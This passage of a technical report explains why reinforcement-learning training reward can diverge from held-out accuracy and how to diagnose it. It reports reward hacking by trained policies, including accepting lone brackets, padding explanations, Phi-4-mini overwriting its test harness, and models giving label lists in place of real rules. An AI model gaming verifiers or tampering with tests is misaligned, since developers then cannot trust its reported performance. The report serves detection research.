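Random misreading lowered the true score about as much, but the noisy checker's score ended below the true one, so nobody would mistake the run for a success. Checking only the decision caused a third kind of failure. The model's decisions were almost always correct from the start, so every rollout in a group earned the same reward, and 137 of the 150 steps produced no update. The outdated rules did little harm because the checker still usually ranked better explanations above worse ones.

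The size of the damage is less certain than its direction. Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the sufficiency experiment in ten further settings with different software, models or numerical precision. The policy always finished below a matching run with the exact reward, but by 0.02 to 0.10, compared with about 0.22 in the original experiment, and in three settings the difference was within two standard errors. A policy can also finish below the exact-reward run without falling below its own starting score, so these repeats support the claim of harm better than the claim that the true score falls.

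Learned process checkers can fail much more severely. Gupta and Joshi report that a 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained on one checker's score fell from 71.1% to 31.2% accuracy on GSM8K. In another of their experiments, rewording the responses removed 43% of the gain in reward, so much of that gain had depended on style.

### Which exploits grew

The exploits that became more common all earned reward on many questions, like the shared wrong answer in the multiplication experiment. The fine-tuned mathematics verifier accepted "{" on most problems, whatever the correct answer was. A logic checker likewise accepted lists of labels in place of general rules on many problems. A padded list of reasons is sufficient for almost any decision, and mentioning more topics helps with most rubrics. By contrast, the bugs that escaped the MBPP tests were different on each task.

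Exploitation began earliest in Huang and colleagues' science run, where the rules recognized fewer than half of the correct answers. Genuine attempts therefore received less reward, which may have increased the shortcut's relative advantage. This is only a plausible explanation, because the science questions also differed from the mathematics problems in other ways.

The shape of the reward curve depends partly on how gradually an exploit raises the score. The model in the access-rule task already named five or six features before training, and each additional one could raise its score a little, so padding increased steadily from early in the run. The weak rubric judge was already giving many false credits at the first check. A lone bracket gets either full reward or none, and the policy hardly ever produced one at first. Huang and colleagues' reward curve therefore showed nothing unusual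 for hundreds of steps, then rose suddenly.

Policies can also exploit unit tests once a single trick works on every task. In an experiment by Wu and Tang that Gupta and Joshi review, the policy, Phi-4-mini, could overwrite the program that ran the tests. Its early attempts to do this failed and became less common, but later ones succeeded. By the end, it tampered with the tests in 99.9% of its responses and solved 1.2% of the problems.

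## When is the held-out score itself wrong?

A held-out score also comes from a program, and it can be wrong in either direction. Training can teach a policy to write its answers where the test program checks for them, so held-out accuracy rises with training reward even though the policy hasn't become better at solving the problems. Training can also move the answers to a place the program doesn't check, so held-out accuracy falsely appears to diverge from training reward. Even when the program reads every answer correctly, the score can be misleading if the model has already seen the test questions, if its starting score was too low, or if the test questions are too similar to the training questions.

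### Answers that the extractor can't find

Lyu measured the improvements of 30.6 and 9.8 points on the same responses to ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. For a question about Anna's average speed, Qwen2.5-7B ended its response with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." before reinforcement learning and put the letter B in a box afterwards. The answer hadn't changed, but an extractor that reads only boxes counts this as an improvement.

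Lyu compares two measures of improvement. The reported gain is the rise in accuracy according to an extractor copied from public evaluation code. The fixed-extractor gain is the rise according to Lyu's own extractor, which reads an answer in a box or one stated explicitly, for example after "the answer is". It marks a response wrong if it finds neither. The difference between the two is the format gain, and the format share is

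$$\text{format share}=\frac{\text{reported gain}-\text{fixed-extractor gain}}{\text{reported gain}}$$

On ARC-Challenge, the format gain is 30.6 − 9.8 = 20.8 points, so the format share is 68%. Other extractors measured very different gains on the same responses:

| What the extractor reads | Gain on ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|
| The last box only | 30.6 points |
| A box or an explicitly stated answer (Lyu's extractor) | 9.8 |
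| A box first, then letters in the text (from Qwen2.5-Math) | 1.0 |
| A line beginning "Answer:" (from OpenAI's simple-evals) | −1.8 |

Even 9.8 points probably overstates the improvement. Lyu's extractor failed to find an answer in 56 of the base model's 500 responses, often because the model had written out the chosen option on a line of its own. It failed on only seven of the trained model's responses. When language models graded the responses to 80 of the questions, both the base and trained models scored 90%. Reinforcement learning may have barely changed how well this model answers such questions.

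The last row of the table shows how an extractor can create a false divergence. The trained models put their answers in boxes, so the simple-evals extractor gave them exactly 0% in most of the out-of-domain comparisons that could be checked. Anyone tracking that score would see training reward climb while held-out accuracy stayed near zero.

Lyu then pooled results from four pairs of seven-billion-parameter models, each consisting of a base model and its successor after reinforcement learning on mathematics. The tests were ARC-Challenge, MMLU and a harder version of MMLU. The average gain was 22.5 points with the public extractors but only 4.0 with Lyu's, which gives a format share of 82%. As a check, language models read 2,720 of the responses without being shown the correct answers or which model had written each one. The format share based on their readings was 77%, but the sample is too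 small to tell whether there is a real difference from 82%.

The format share depends on where each model writes its answers. It was 79% when the prompt asked for a box and 86% when it didn't. It was 2.1% (95% interval −18.5% to 19.9%) for a 32-billion-parameter pair trained with DAPO's method, whose base model already boxed nearly every answer when asked. With only one such pair, we can't tell whether size, training method or the choice of base model made the difference.

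The effect was also close to zero on open-ended mathematics, where the base models and their successors boxed almost every answer. The 82% therefore applies to these multiple-choice tests and mostly to extractors that look for a box first. Lyu didn't reproduce any published evaluation, so the figure isn't an estimate of how much published gains are inflated.

### Questions from the model's past

A test question that isn't in the reinforcement learning training set may still have been in the model's pretraining data, which includes text from the web. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested for this contamination by giving models the first part of a question and asking them to continue. Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the question with the original words, "it true that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power?", and gave the correct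 answer, 7. Llama-3.1-8B completed it as a different question.

The table shows how often two models reproduced the rest of a question exactly from its first 60%.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the incomplete MATH-500 questions. Both models completed a few AIME 2025 questions when shown the first 80%, so some endings are easy to guess. But guessing can't explain a rate above 50% on MATH-500 and zero on newer tests.

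Wu and colleagues then built a test that no model could have memorized. A program generated arithmetic expressions from random numbers, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on problems with 5 or 10 operations. The model gave exact answers too rarely to learn from them alone, so the correct reward fell gradually from 1 to 0 as the error grew. With this reward, the model improved steadily and eventually scored above the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable improvement, while rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse.

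They conclude that contamination causes the improvements other researchers obtained on MATH-500 with random rewards. The contamination is well established, but this conclusion is less certain. Random arithmetic differs from competition mathematics in much more than novelty, and its answers are long decimals that a model rarely gets exactly right. A better comparison would use new competition questions as difficult as the old ones.

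### Improvement from random rewards

Wu and colleagues set out to explain the results of *Spurious Rewards* (2025), in which Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 300 steps with several kinds of reward. Most of these rewards carried little or no information about whether an answer was correct. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

| What earned reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
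|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| A particular wrong answer that the model often gave | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

With the coin-flip reward, the average reward stays near 0.5 throughout training while held-out accuracy rises by more than 20 points. This reverses the usual divergence and shows that a rising test score doesn't prove the model learned anything from the reward. A coin flip has J = 0, and Rad and colleagues' Python run with J = 0 ended almost where it began, as their theory predicts. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, Llama and OLMo models also gained little from random rewards, and some got worse.

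Researchers have proposed three main explanations. In the February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, GRPO's cap on how much one update can change a token's probability. Suppose the cap is 20%. A token with a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6 before the cap blocks further increases. A token at 0.85 would have to reach 1.02 to hit the cap, which is impossible, so the cap never blocks its rise but still limits its fall. Random upward and downward updates therefore don't cancel exactly, and tokens that were already likely tend to become more likely.

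Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found a similar bias in a much simpler setting, a choice between two actions with the same expected reward. GRPO drifted towards whichever action the starting policy preferred, but REINFORCE, an older and simpler method, didn't. According to Chen, Li and colleagues, though, Oertell and colleagues doubt the larger claim because random rewards didn't consistently improve reasoning in their experiments and sometimes harmed it.

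According to Shao and colleagues, clipping makes Qwen2.5-Math-7B more likely to write Python code as part of its reasoning, although the model can't run the code. The share of responses containing code rose from 65% to over 90%. Before training, responses with code were correct 60.9% of the time and the rest 28.0%, which matches the starting score (0.65 × 60.9 + 0.35 × 28.0 = 49.4). If accuracy within each group stayed the same, using code in every response would raise the score only to 60.9%. More frequent code can therefore account for at most 11.5 points of the 21.4-point gain, and the rest would have to come from higher accuracy within one or both groups.

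Wu and colleagues accept that clipping favours likely tokens but argue that it strengthens memorized answers. Shao and colleagues' own results on AIME give this some support. Random rewards raised accuracy by 10.2 points on the 2024 questions. On the 2025 questions, which are newer than the model, no reward except the true one raised accuracy by more than 4.5 points. Each year has only 30 questions, so the difference is suggestive at best.

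Wu and colleagues also found that responses before and after random-reward training overlapped much more on MATH-500 than on ten-step arithmetic (0.60 against 0.25 on a scale where 1 means identical text). Training with correct rewards produced nearly the same contrast (0.56 against 0.19), which weakens this result as evidence of recall. Responses may simply vary less on MATH-500 questions than on arithmetic ones.

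The third explanation is that random rewards help models that are already strong on the questions. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with and without clipping. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it, which is hard to reconcile with clipping as the cause. The paper also calculates that clipping's contribution to an update is at least 17 times smaller than the random push from the rewards. This calculation is less convincing than the runs without clipping, because independent random pushes partly cancel. Their total grows with the square root of the number of steps, while a constant bias grows in proportion to the number of steps. A bias 17 times smaller would therefore catch up after about 17² = 289 steps, roughly the length of Shao and colleagues' runs.

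To explain why strong models benefit, Chen and colleagues calculate how much of the reward's push towards correct responses is lost when the reward is random. If *n* of *G* rollouts are correct, the expected loss is

$$\frac{n(G-n)}{G}$$

The expression equals 4 when 8 of 16 rollouts are correct and 1.75 when 14 are, so strong models lose less. But it also equals the whole push that an exact reward would supply, so the average remaining push is zero in both cases. The formula may explain why strong models' accuracy fluctuates less, but not why it rises.

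Chen and colleagues show that gains from random rewards aren't limited to Qwen. A Llama model trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of random rewards, before its unclipped training became unstable. They present this as evidence against contamination as the explanation, although they note that both the original Llama model and DeepSeek-R1 show signs of contamination on MATH-500. They also found little gain in the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, whereas Shao and colleagues found a clear but slower gain in that model.

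*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gives a newer explanation based on what a model can already do with the information in its prompt. In one experiment, a version of OLMo-2 was trained with random rewards on strings of random tokens, and the outcome depended on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem came before the string. If an instruction prompts useful behaviour, some random updates can reinforce it. This helps explain why models differ, but something still has to make the helpful updates outweigh the harmful ones.

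Gupta and Joshi consider the question open because the studies use different prompts, models and clipping settings. The explanations are also compatible, because clipping could strengthen code in one response and a memorized answer in another.

### Base models that score too low

A large part of the gain may come from measuring the model's score before training too low. In a May 2025 essay, *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including the first release of *Spurious Rewards*. Most of the papers reported a score for the starting model that was well below the one in Qwen's official releases or in standardized evaluations. Quite a few of the trained models scored lower than their starting models did in those better measurements. Chandak and colleagues suspect that the low starting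 scores came from unsuitable prompts and sampling temperatures, limits on response length, and extractors that missed answers.

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* reports a baseline MATH-500 score of about 64% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while Shao and colleagues report 49.4%. Training with random rewards raised the model's score by 21.4 points, from 49.4% to 70.8%, which is only about 7 points above the higher baseline. Training that rewarded any boxed answer raised it to 63.2%, slightly below that baseline.

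The gains may still be real, because a better evaluation might raise the trained model's score as much as it raised the original model's. Checking this requires evaluating both models in the better way, which Chandak and colleagues said they couldn't do because the trained models hadn't been released. But they are right that an improvement isn't good evidence of new reasoning ability if a different prompt or extractor can produce it without training.

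Wu and colleagues' measurements suggest that much of the gain from random rewards would disappear if the untrained model were tested without its official template. That model scored roughly 70% on MATH-500 without the template and about 20 points less with it, and training with random rewards brought it to about the higher score. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign of recall, but a model could also recover from an unsuitable template on questions it had never seen.

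The closest thing to a reply is *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post by the Spurious Rewards team that doesn't mention the essay. It reports that the results hold with several prompts, but that different prompts can give different baselines. In one example, surrounding each question with meaningless placeholder text raised the untrained model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt, almost as much as random rewards added.

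A baseline that is too low can also hide a stall, because held-out accuracy keeps rising with training reward until better formatting stops raising the score.

### A test split too similar to the training split

Developers usually create a test set by setting aside some questions from the same collection as the training set. To find out how much such a test reveals, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, trained one copy of a model on a benchmark's training questions and another on its test questions, then tested both on the test questions. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

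| Benchmark | Untrained | Trained on training split | Trained on test split |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.8% | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| GSM8K | 88.4% | 91.7% | 91.9% |
| DeepScaleR | 35.7% | 42.4% | 42.6% |
| HeadQA (healthcare) | 52.2% | 75.2% | 75.6% |

Training on the test questions gave almost no advantage. Chen and colleagues express the difference as a share of the second model's score and call it the Oracle Performance Gap. The "oracle" is a model trained on the test questions, not an exact scorer. The gap was also small for a Llama model, the DAPO training method and several non-mathematical question sets.

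Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given solutions, produced a much larger gap on MATH. The model scored 42.0% after fine-tuning on the training questions and 64.2% after fine-tuning on the test questions. Both scores are below the 68.8% the model scored before fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning had damaged it in other ways, and the gap doesn't isolate the effect of training on the test questions.

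Chen and colleagues conclude that such benchmarks can no longer distinguish real generalization from a good fit to the benchmark. A more favourable reading is that the policy learned skills that worked equally well on seen and unseen questions of the same kind. In the chain of values from the start of this report, the seen-question part was close to zero. It may not stay there in a longer run. These models made five passes over their questions, and in the 20-pass MATH run described earlier, training success kept rising after the fifth pass while held-out accuracy stayed flat.

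Both readings imply that this kind of split can't detect a shortcut that works on the whole collection. To test this, Chen and colleagues trained models on 2,000 problems with similar content, then tested them on five sets of increasingly different problems. Training raised the seven-billion-parameter model's score by 7.25 points on the most similar set, 5 on the middle one and 1.25 on the next, but lowered it by 2.5 on the least similar. Each set had only 80 problems, so the loss amounts to two problems and could be chance. The steady decline in gains is more convincing, especially since a smaller model showed the same pattern.

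An average can also hide differences within a collection of questions. Five models, each trained on a different difficulty level of MATH, averaged between 78.6% and 80.1% across all levels. But on the hardest questions, the model trained at that level scored 9.1 points above the average of the other four. It was tested on the same questions it had trained on, so some of its advantage may come from memorization rather than greater skill at hard mathematics.

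Chen and colleagues also rewrote problems to contradict a familiar rule, such as the usual order of arithmetic operations. Accuracy fell from 74.8% on ordinary problems to 41.2% on the altered ones. The trained model often ignored the new rule, but an untrained model might ignore it just as often, so the drop alone doesn't show that reinforcement learning caused this.

### One attempt or many

Two checkpoints can change places when the test program changes how it generates responses. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token and so gives one response per question. Sampled decoding draws several responses at random and averages their accuracy. A third measure, pass@*k*, counts a question as solved if at least one of *k* sampled responses is correct. If a response is correct with probability *p*, the expected value of pass@*k* on that question is

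$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose an early checkpoint has a 60% chance of answering correctly on each of three quarters of the questions, and a 10% chance on each of the rest. Greedy decoding gets the first group right and the second wrong. A later checkpoint always solves 72% of the questions and never solves the others.

| Measure | Early checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 75% | 72% |
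| Sampled average | 47.5% | 72% |
| pass@16 | 95.4% | 72% |

Training has made the later checkpoint far more reliable. Greedy accuracy still falls slightly, because the early checkpoint's unreliability did not affect greedy decoding. Pass@16 falls a lot because the later checkpoint has lost its occasional successes on hard questions. A team that compares training reward, which is averaged over sampled rollouts, with greedy test accuracy may see a divergence caused entirely by decoding.

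Real differences between greedy and sampled scores are usually smaller. In Wu and colleagues' tests without a template, switching between greedy decoding and an average of 16 samples changed five models' MATH-500 scores by roughly 1 to 4 points, which is still enough to reverse the order of two similar checkpoints.

The differences with pass@*k* can be much larger. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares base models with the same models after RLVR. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at *k* = 128. Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR mainly makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already reach, and that it reduces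 the range of problems the model can solve.

Lucky guesses can inflate pass@*k* in mathematics. The guessing policy described earlier, which knows only the form of each MATH answer, is right about 1.5% of the time with one attempt, but with 128 attempts it would get at least one correct answer on about 41% of the problems. To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the successful responses to some of the hardest questions that the models had solved. On GSM8K, they found at least one response with valid reasoning for 24 of the base model's 25 questions and 23 of the trained model's 25. On AIME 2024, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. The base models' successes on these questions were therefore mostly not due to luck, although the sample is small.

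A fall in pass@128 matters to someone who plans to sample many responses and can recognize a correct one, such as a programmer with good tests. The sampled average is more relevant to a user who sees a single response.

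## How can a diverging run be diagnosed?

A team can measure the four parts of the gap between training reward and held-out accuracy from stored checkpoints, without retraining. It needs the checkpoint from step 0 and a later one, a sample of rollouts from each, the exact prompts and the answer keys. The first test takes the least compute, because it only rescores the stored rollouts with a second scorer. The later tests need new responses, first to fresh questions of the training kind, then to the same questions in the held-out evaluation's prompt template, and finally to questions whose answers are distributed differently. Each test keeps the earlier changes and adds one more.

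Some divergences disappear when the scores themselves are checked, before any other diagnosis. In *What Broke & Why*, a book on failed training runs, Verma (2026) advises looking at the separate components of the reward when reward rises and test scores fall. If a test score doesn't reproduce, the things to check are sample size, decoding and answer extraction. At this stage, points for formatting should be excluded from the training reward, and both scores should use the same decoding settings.

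### An invented run

In an invented example, a policy trains for 400 steps on four-option science questions. Option A is correct for 40% of the training questions and 25% of the test questions. The training verifier accepts a response if the correct letter appears anywhere in its last line. The test scorer, which is also the reference scorer, grades a single final choice.

| What is scored | Step 0 | Step 400 | Added to the gap since step 0 |
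|---|---|---|---|
| Training rollouts, training verifier | 0.40 | 0.80 | |
| Same rollouts, reference scorer | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.18 (scorer) |
| Fresh questions of the training kind | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.04 (memorised questions) |
| Same fresh questions, test template | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.06 (template) |
| Test questions, test template | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.10 (distribution) |

The gap grew by 0.38, from 0.05 at step 0 to 0.43 at step 400. The scorer accounts for nearly half of that growth. If the team doubted the test's own scorer, it could use a better one in every row after the first and add a last row for the score the test reports.

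### Scoring the rollouts again

In the invented run, the same 500 rollouts score 0.80 with the training verifier and 0.62 with the reference scorer. A drop like this means the verifier accepts some responses that the reference rejects. To find out which scorer is right, someone has to read the responses on which they disagree. Here the verifier alone accepted 100 responses, most of which named two options, as in "A or C". The 10 that only the reference accepted gave the text of the correct option without its letter.

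Recording the disagreements in both directions is useful because they can cancel. At step 0 both scorers gave 0.40, yet they disagreed on 16 responses, eight each way.

The share of accepted responses that are wrong is a natural number to track over time, but pooling all the questions can make it misleading. Li and colleagues point out that the pooled share can change even if training leaves the mix of accepted answers on every question unchanged, because questions with a larger wrong share may get more of their responses accepted as training goes on. In their multiplication task, this effect alone raised the pooled share by 5.7 points. Calculating the share for each question and then averaging avoids the problem. They also advise checking whether the model gives an accepted wrong answer on many questions, since training tends to amplify those errors.

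When a verifier gives partial scores, how it ranks responses also matters, because GRPO learns from comparisons within a group. On the access-rule task, Arunkumar and colleagues found that the checker for sufficient reasons ranked the wrong explanation higher in 20.8% of selections. The checker that scored only the decision did no better than chance.

### An interval for each part

The two scores in the first comparison come from the same responses, and the interval should use that. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends taking the difference on each question instead of comparing two averages. If $d_i$ is the difference on question *i* and $\bar d$ is its mean over *n* questions, the 95% interval is

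$$\bar d\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sum_i(d_i-\bar d)^2}{n(n-1)}}$$

With one rollout per question, *d* is +1 on 100 questions, −1 on 10 and 0 on the other 390. The mean is 90/500 = 0.18. The sum of squared deviations is 110 − 500 × 0.18² = 93.8, which gives 0.18 ± 0.038. Treating the two scores as if they came from separate sets of questions would widen the margin to ±0.055.

For each question, the growth since step 0 is the difference at step 400 minus the difference at step 0. The table assumes 500 questions in each set and one response per question.

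| Part | Growth | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer | 0.18 | 0.14 to 0.22 |
| Memorised questions | 0.04 | −0.03 to 0.11 |
| Template | 0.06 | −0.01 to 0.13 |
| Distribution | 0.10 | 0.03 to 0.17 |

The intervals for memorised questions and distribution are wide because those parts compare different questions, so the variances of the two sets add. (The standard deviation of the change on a question is assumed to be 0.6.) The template part compares the same questions, but it is still noisy because the policy writes new responses, and two responses to the same question often disagree. Here the two templates give different results on 30% of questions at each checkpoint. From these numbers, the team can conclude that the scorer and the distribution contribute, but not that the policy memorised anything.

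Sampling more responses per question would narrow the template interval considerably. In Miller's example, where questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, sampling four responses per question instead of one halves the variance of a score. The formula needs each question's average score, because 2,000 responses to 500 questions aren't 2,000 independent results. Related questions aren't independent either. On a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent.

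A held-out curve can look smooth and still be several points away from the score on another equally good set of questions, because every checkpoint answers the same questions (Wang, 2025, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*). Wang also found that averaging over stored checkpoints can make comparisons between training runs more precise with little extra compute. On 500 software tasks, the difference between two runs was 1.7 standard errors with one prediction per task, and 3.5 when each task's results were averaged over five consecutive checkpoints. This works when the randomness of responses is the larger source of noise, which Wang found to be typical in paired comparisons. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired method to more than two models, so it can be used for a series of checkpoints.

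None of these intervals covers the variation between training runs. A second run with another random seed might split its gap differently.

### Fresh questions and a different prompt

The best source of fresh questions is a part of the training collection that the team set aside before the run. If the team filtered the training questions by how often the untrained model solved them, it has to filter the fresh ones the same way. Comparing the scores on both sets at step 0 helps check that they match. In the invented run, the starting policy scores 0.40 on both, so the fresh questions are about as hard as the training questions, at least for that policy.

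If reward dropped sharply on fresh questions from the same collection, part of it would depend on having practised the training questions. The drop wouldn't show whether the policy had memorised answers or learned methods that suit only a few questions. Even if the drop were small, the policy could still be using a shortcut that works throughout the collection.

Changing the template can lower the score because the training prompt contained a cue, because the policy depends on the prompt's exact wording, or because the answers moved to a place the scorer doesn't read. The failed responses usually show whether the answers moved. To tell the other two causes apart, the team can remove one piece of the training template at a time, such as a label, a worked example or a question number. If the score falls when a label is removed but not when the instructions are reworded, the label was probably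 a cue. Results from one test template may not hold for others, which could lower the score more or not at all.

### Moving the answers

With multiple-choice questions, shuffling the options changes only the answer distribution. Showing each question four times, with the correct option once in each position, is better still. The four versions count as one cluster in the interval calculation.

Suppose the team in the invented run shuffles the answer options of the fresh questions and uses the test template. Shuffling leaves the step 0 score at 0.38 but lowers the step 400 score from 0.50 to 0.43. Answer position then explains 0.07 of the 0.10 in the distribution part, and the remaining 0.03 comes from topic, difficulty or something else about the test questions. With the effects of the scorer, the memorised questions, the template and the preference for A removed, accuracy rose by only five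 points over the 400 steps.

Open-ended questions have no options to shuffle, and the form of their answers tends to change with difficulty. Distribution-matched evaluation therefore uses two sets of fresh questions that differ in answer form but match in topic, difficulty and length. The team sorts a large pool of questions into groups by these three properties, such as medium-difficulty geometry questions of 30 to 60 words, and draws equal numbers with integer and non-integer answers from each group.

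A measure of question difficulty shouldn't depend on the policy, because the policy's success rate includes any gains from shortcuts it has learned. *Variation in Verification* (2025) measures difficulty by the average success rate of 15 models, with 64 responses from each. A few models with fewer responses each would be enough to sort questions into broad difficulty groups, as long as none of the models was trained in the run under investigation.

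An invented example shows how much matching can change the result:

| Difficulty | Integer answers: share of set, accuracy | Other answers: share of set, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80%, 90% | 40%, 85% |
| Hard | 20%, 40% | 60%, 35% |

The policy scores 80% on the questions with integer answers and 55% on the others, but this gap would shrink from 25 points to 5 if both sets had the same mix of easy and hard questions. If the 5-point gap was already there at step 0, training on integers didn't cause it. Matching the sets accounts only for the properties that someone thought to measure, so it gives weaker evidence than shuffling the options of a single question.

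Multiple-choice training and test sets should also have the same number of options, and their wrong options should come from the same source. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) describes an experiment that cut ten-option training questions to two or four options and then used a model to write new options. Results improved when the number of options in training was closer to the number in the test, but the size of the improvement depended on the model.

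Wrong options written by a model can reveal which option is correct. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small model to pick the correct option without seeing the question. It reached 39% on MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, which adds wrong options written by GPT-4 Turbo and where chance is 10%. A policy trained on such options can learn to recognise their style, which raises training reward but doesn't help on a test without them. Shuffling the options' positions won't expose this.

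### Two controls

The best constant answer is the single response that would earn the most reward if given to every question. Counting the answer keys is usually enough to find its score. In the invented run, that score is 0.40 on the training questions (always A) and 0.25 on the test. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) uses the same control, where always choosing the option most often correct in training scores about 28% on the test.

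The count isn't enough if the verifier accepts responses that aren't in the answer key, such as the single bracket in Huang and colleagues' experiments. The team should therefore also run a few fixed strings through the verifier, including an empty response and whatever the policy now repeats most often.

A training reward close to the score for always answering A suggests that the policy may have learned little beyond giving that answer. A reward well above that score, like the 0.80 here, rules out a policy that always answers A, but the policy could still be solving some questions and answering A on the rest.

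The other control removes the question and keeps the template. For an open-ended question, this leaves nothing to solve, so a score clearly above that of the best constant answer means that the template contains a cue. This control would expose Zhang, Liu and colleagues' disguised answer, because a policy that copies the question number still answers 39 when the text of question 39 is removed.

Multiple-choice questions are harder to interpret because the options remain when the question is removed. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 models only the options. GPT-5 got 55.7% right on science questions from ARC, where random guessing would get about 25%. The models often guessed what the question had been, so much of this accuracy didn't come from a trivial trick. When they chose the correct option, their guess matched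 the real question 83% of the time, compared with 9% when they chose a wrong one.

Other successes did come from superficial cues. One question was about which object best demonstrates an exothermic reaction, and the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given only the options, chose the engine because it was the only one not found in a kitchen. When Balepur and colleagues replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle. Changing one property of the correct option can therefore confirm a suspected cue, which the overall score can't do.

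It is useful to compare the score without the question to the step-0 checkpoint's, since a model may be good at guessing from the options before any reinforcement learning. Suppose this score rises from 0.26 to 0.41 in the invented run, as judged by the reference scorer. Always answering A would score 0.40, so the policy has probably learned to fall back on A and hasn't found a better cue. With the question, it scores 0.58. The difference between 0.58 and 0.41 is 29% of the score with the question, and this is the share of accuracy that depends on the removed text. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) uses this measure for questions asked without their context.

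The policy may still use the question in the other 71%, since it may rely on a cue only when it has nothing better. A low score can also understate reliance on cues if the model declines to answer an incomplete prompt. Balepur and colleagues saw slightly lower scores with a more standard prompt, mainly because models abstained, so refusals should be counted separately. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* includes a variant that may avoid refusals by pairing each question with the options of another. The prompt then looks complete, and a model that reads the question should fall to chance accuracy.

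### A reference scorer made by renaming

Re-scoring, or cross-verifier evaluation, requires a better scorer than the one that gave the reward. For some tasks, a small change to the problem provides one. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) used logic puzzles about trains. The model sees a list of trains and their cars, with each train labelled eastbound or westbound, and has to write a rule that explains the labels. For example, if train0 has a red car and goes east, and train1 has a blue car and goes west, a good rule is that a train goes east if it has a red car.

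Helff and colleagues test for shortcuts in puzzles that ask for a rule separating eastbound trains from westbound ones. The ordinary checker applies the answer to the trains the model was shown and compares the labels, so it accepts a list such as "train0 goes east, train1 goes west" as well as a real rule. They therefore check every answer again on a copy of the puzzle in which the trains and cars have new names but the same colours and other properties. A rule about red cars still works on the copy, but the list fails because no train is named train0 any more. An answer that passes on the original and fails on the copy counts as a shortcut.

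They gave each model 1,000 puzzles in four levels of difficulty. The last two columns cover the hardest 250.

| Model | Shortcuts, all puzzles | Shortcuts, hardest | Solved by a real rule, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, low reasoning effort | 0 | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 32 | 18 | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 83 | 59 | 44% |
| GPT-5 nano | 368 | 184 | 3% |
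| OLMo-3 32B | 0 | 0 | 2% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 13 | 7 | 2% |

The other nine models took no shortcuts: OLMo-3 7B, three Ministral-3 models, the chat version of GPT-5, GPT-4.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4 Turbo. (For GPT-5 mini at high effort, the paper's text gives 84 shortcuts, while its counts by difficulty add up to 83.)

The choice of scorer can reverse a ranking. On the hardest puzzles, the ordinary checker would give GPT-5 nano about 77% and GPT-5 about 50%, although GPT-5 nano found a real rule for only 3%. Some of the lists were also hard to spot by eye. GPT-5 once phrased a list of individual cars as a rule, saying that a train goes east if it has this car or that car.

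More reasoning effort increased both real solutions and shortcuts. At high effort, GPT-5 mini gave a shortcut on 42% of the hardest puzzles it didn't truly solve, compared with 9% at medium effort. So the extra shortcuts didn't come from having more unsolved puzzles.

Helff and colleagues conclude that shortcuts are specific to models trained with RLVR. Their comparison between models only weakly supports this, because they had to assume how OpenAI trained its models, and two OLMo-3 models trained with RLVR took no shortcuts. The comparison between OLMo-3 and OLMo-3.1 is more informative, because the later model had a longer period of RLVR in the same setup and the number of shortcuts rose from 0 to 13.

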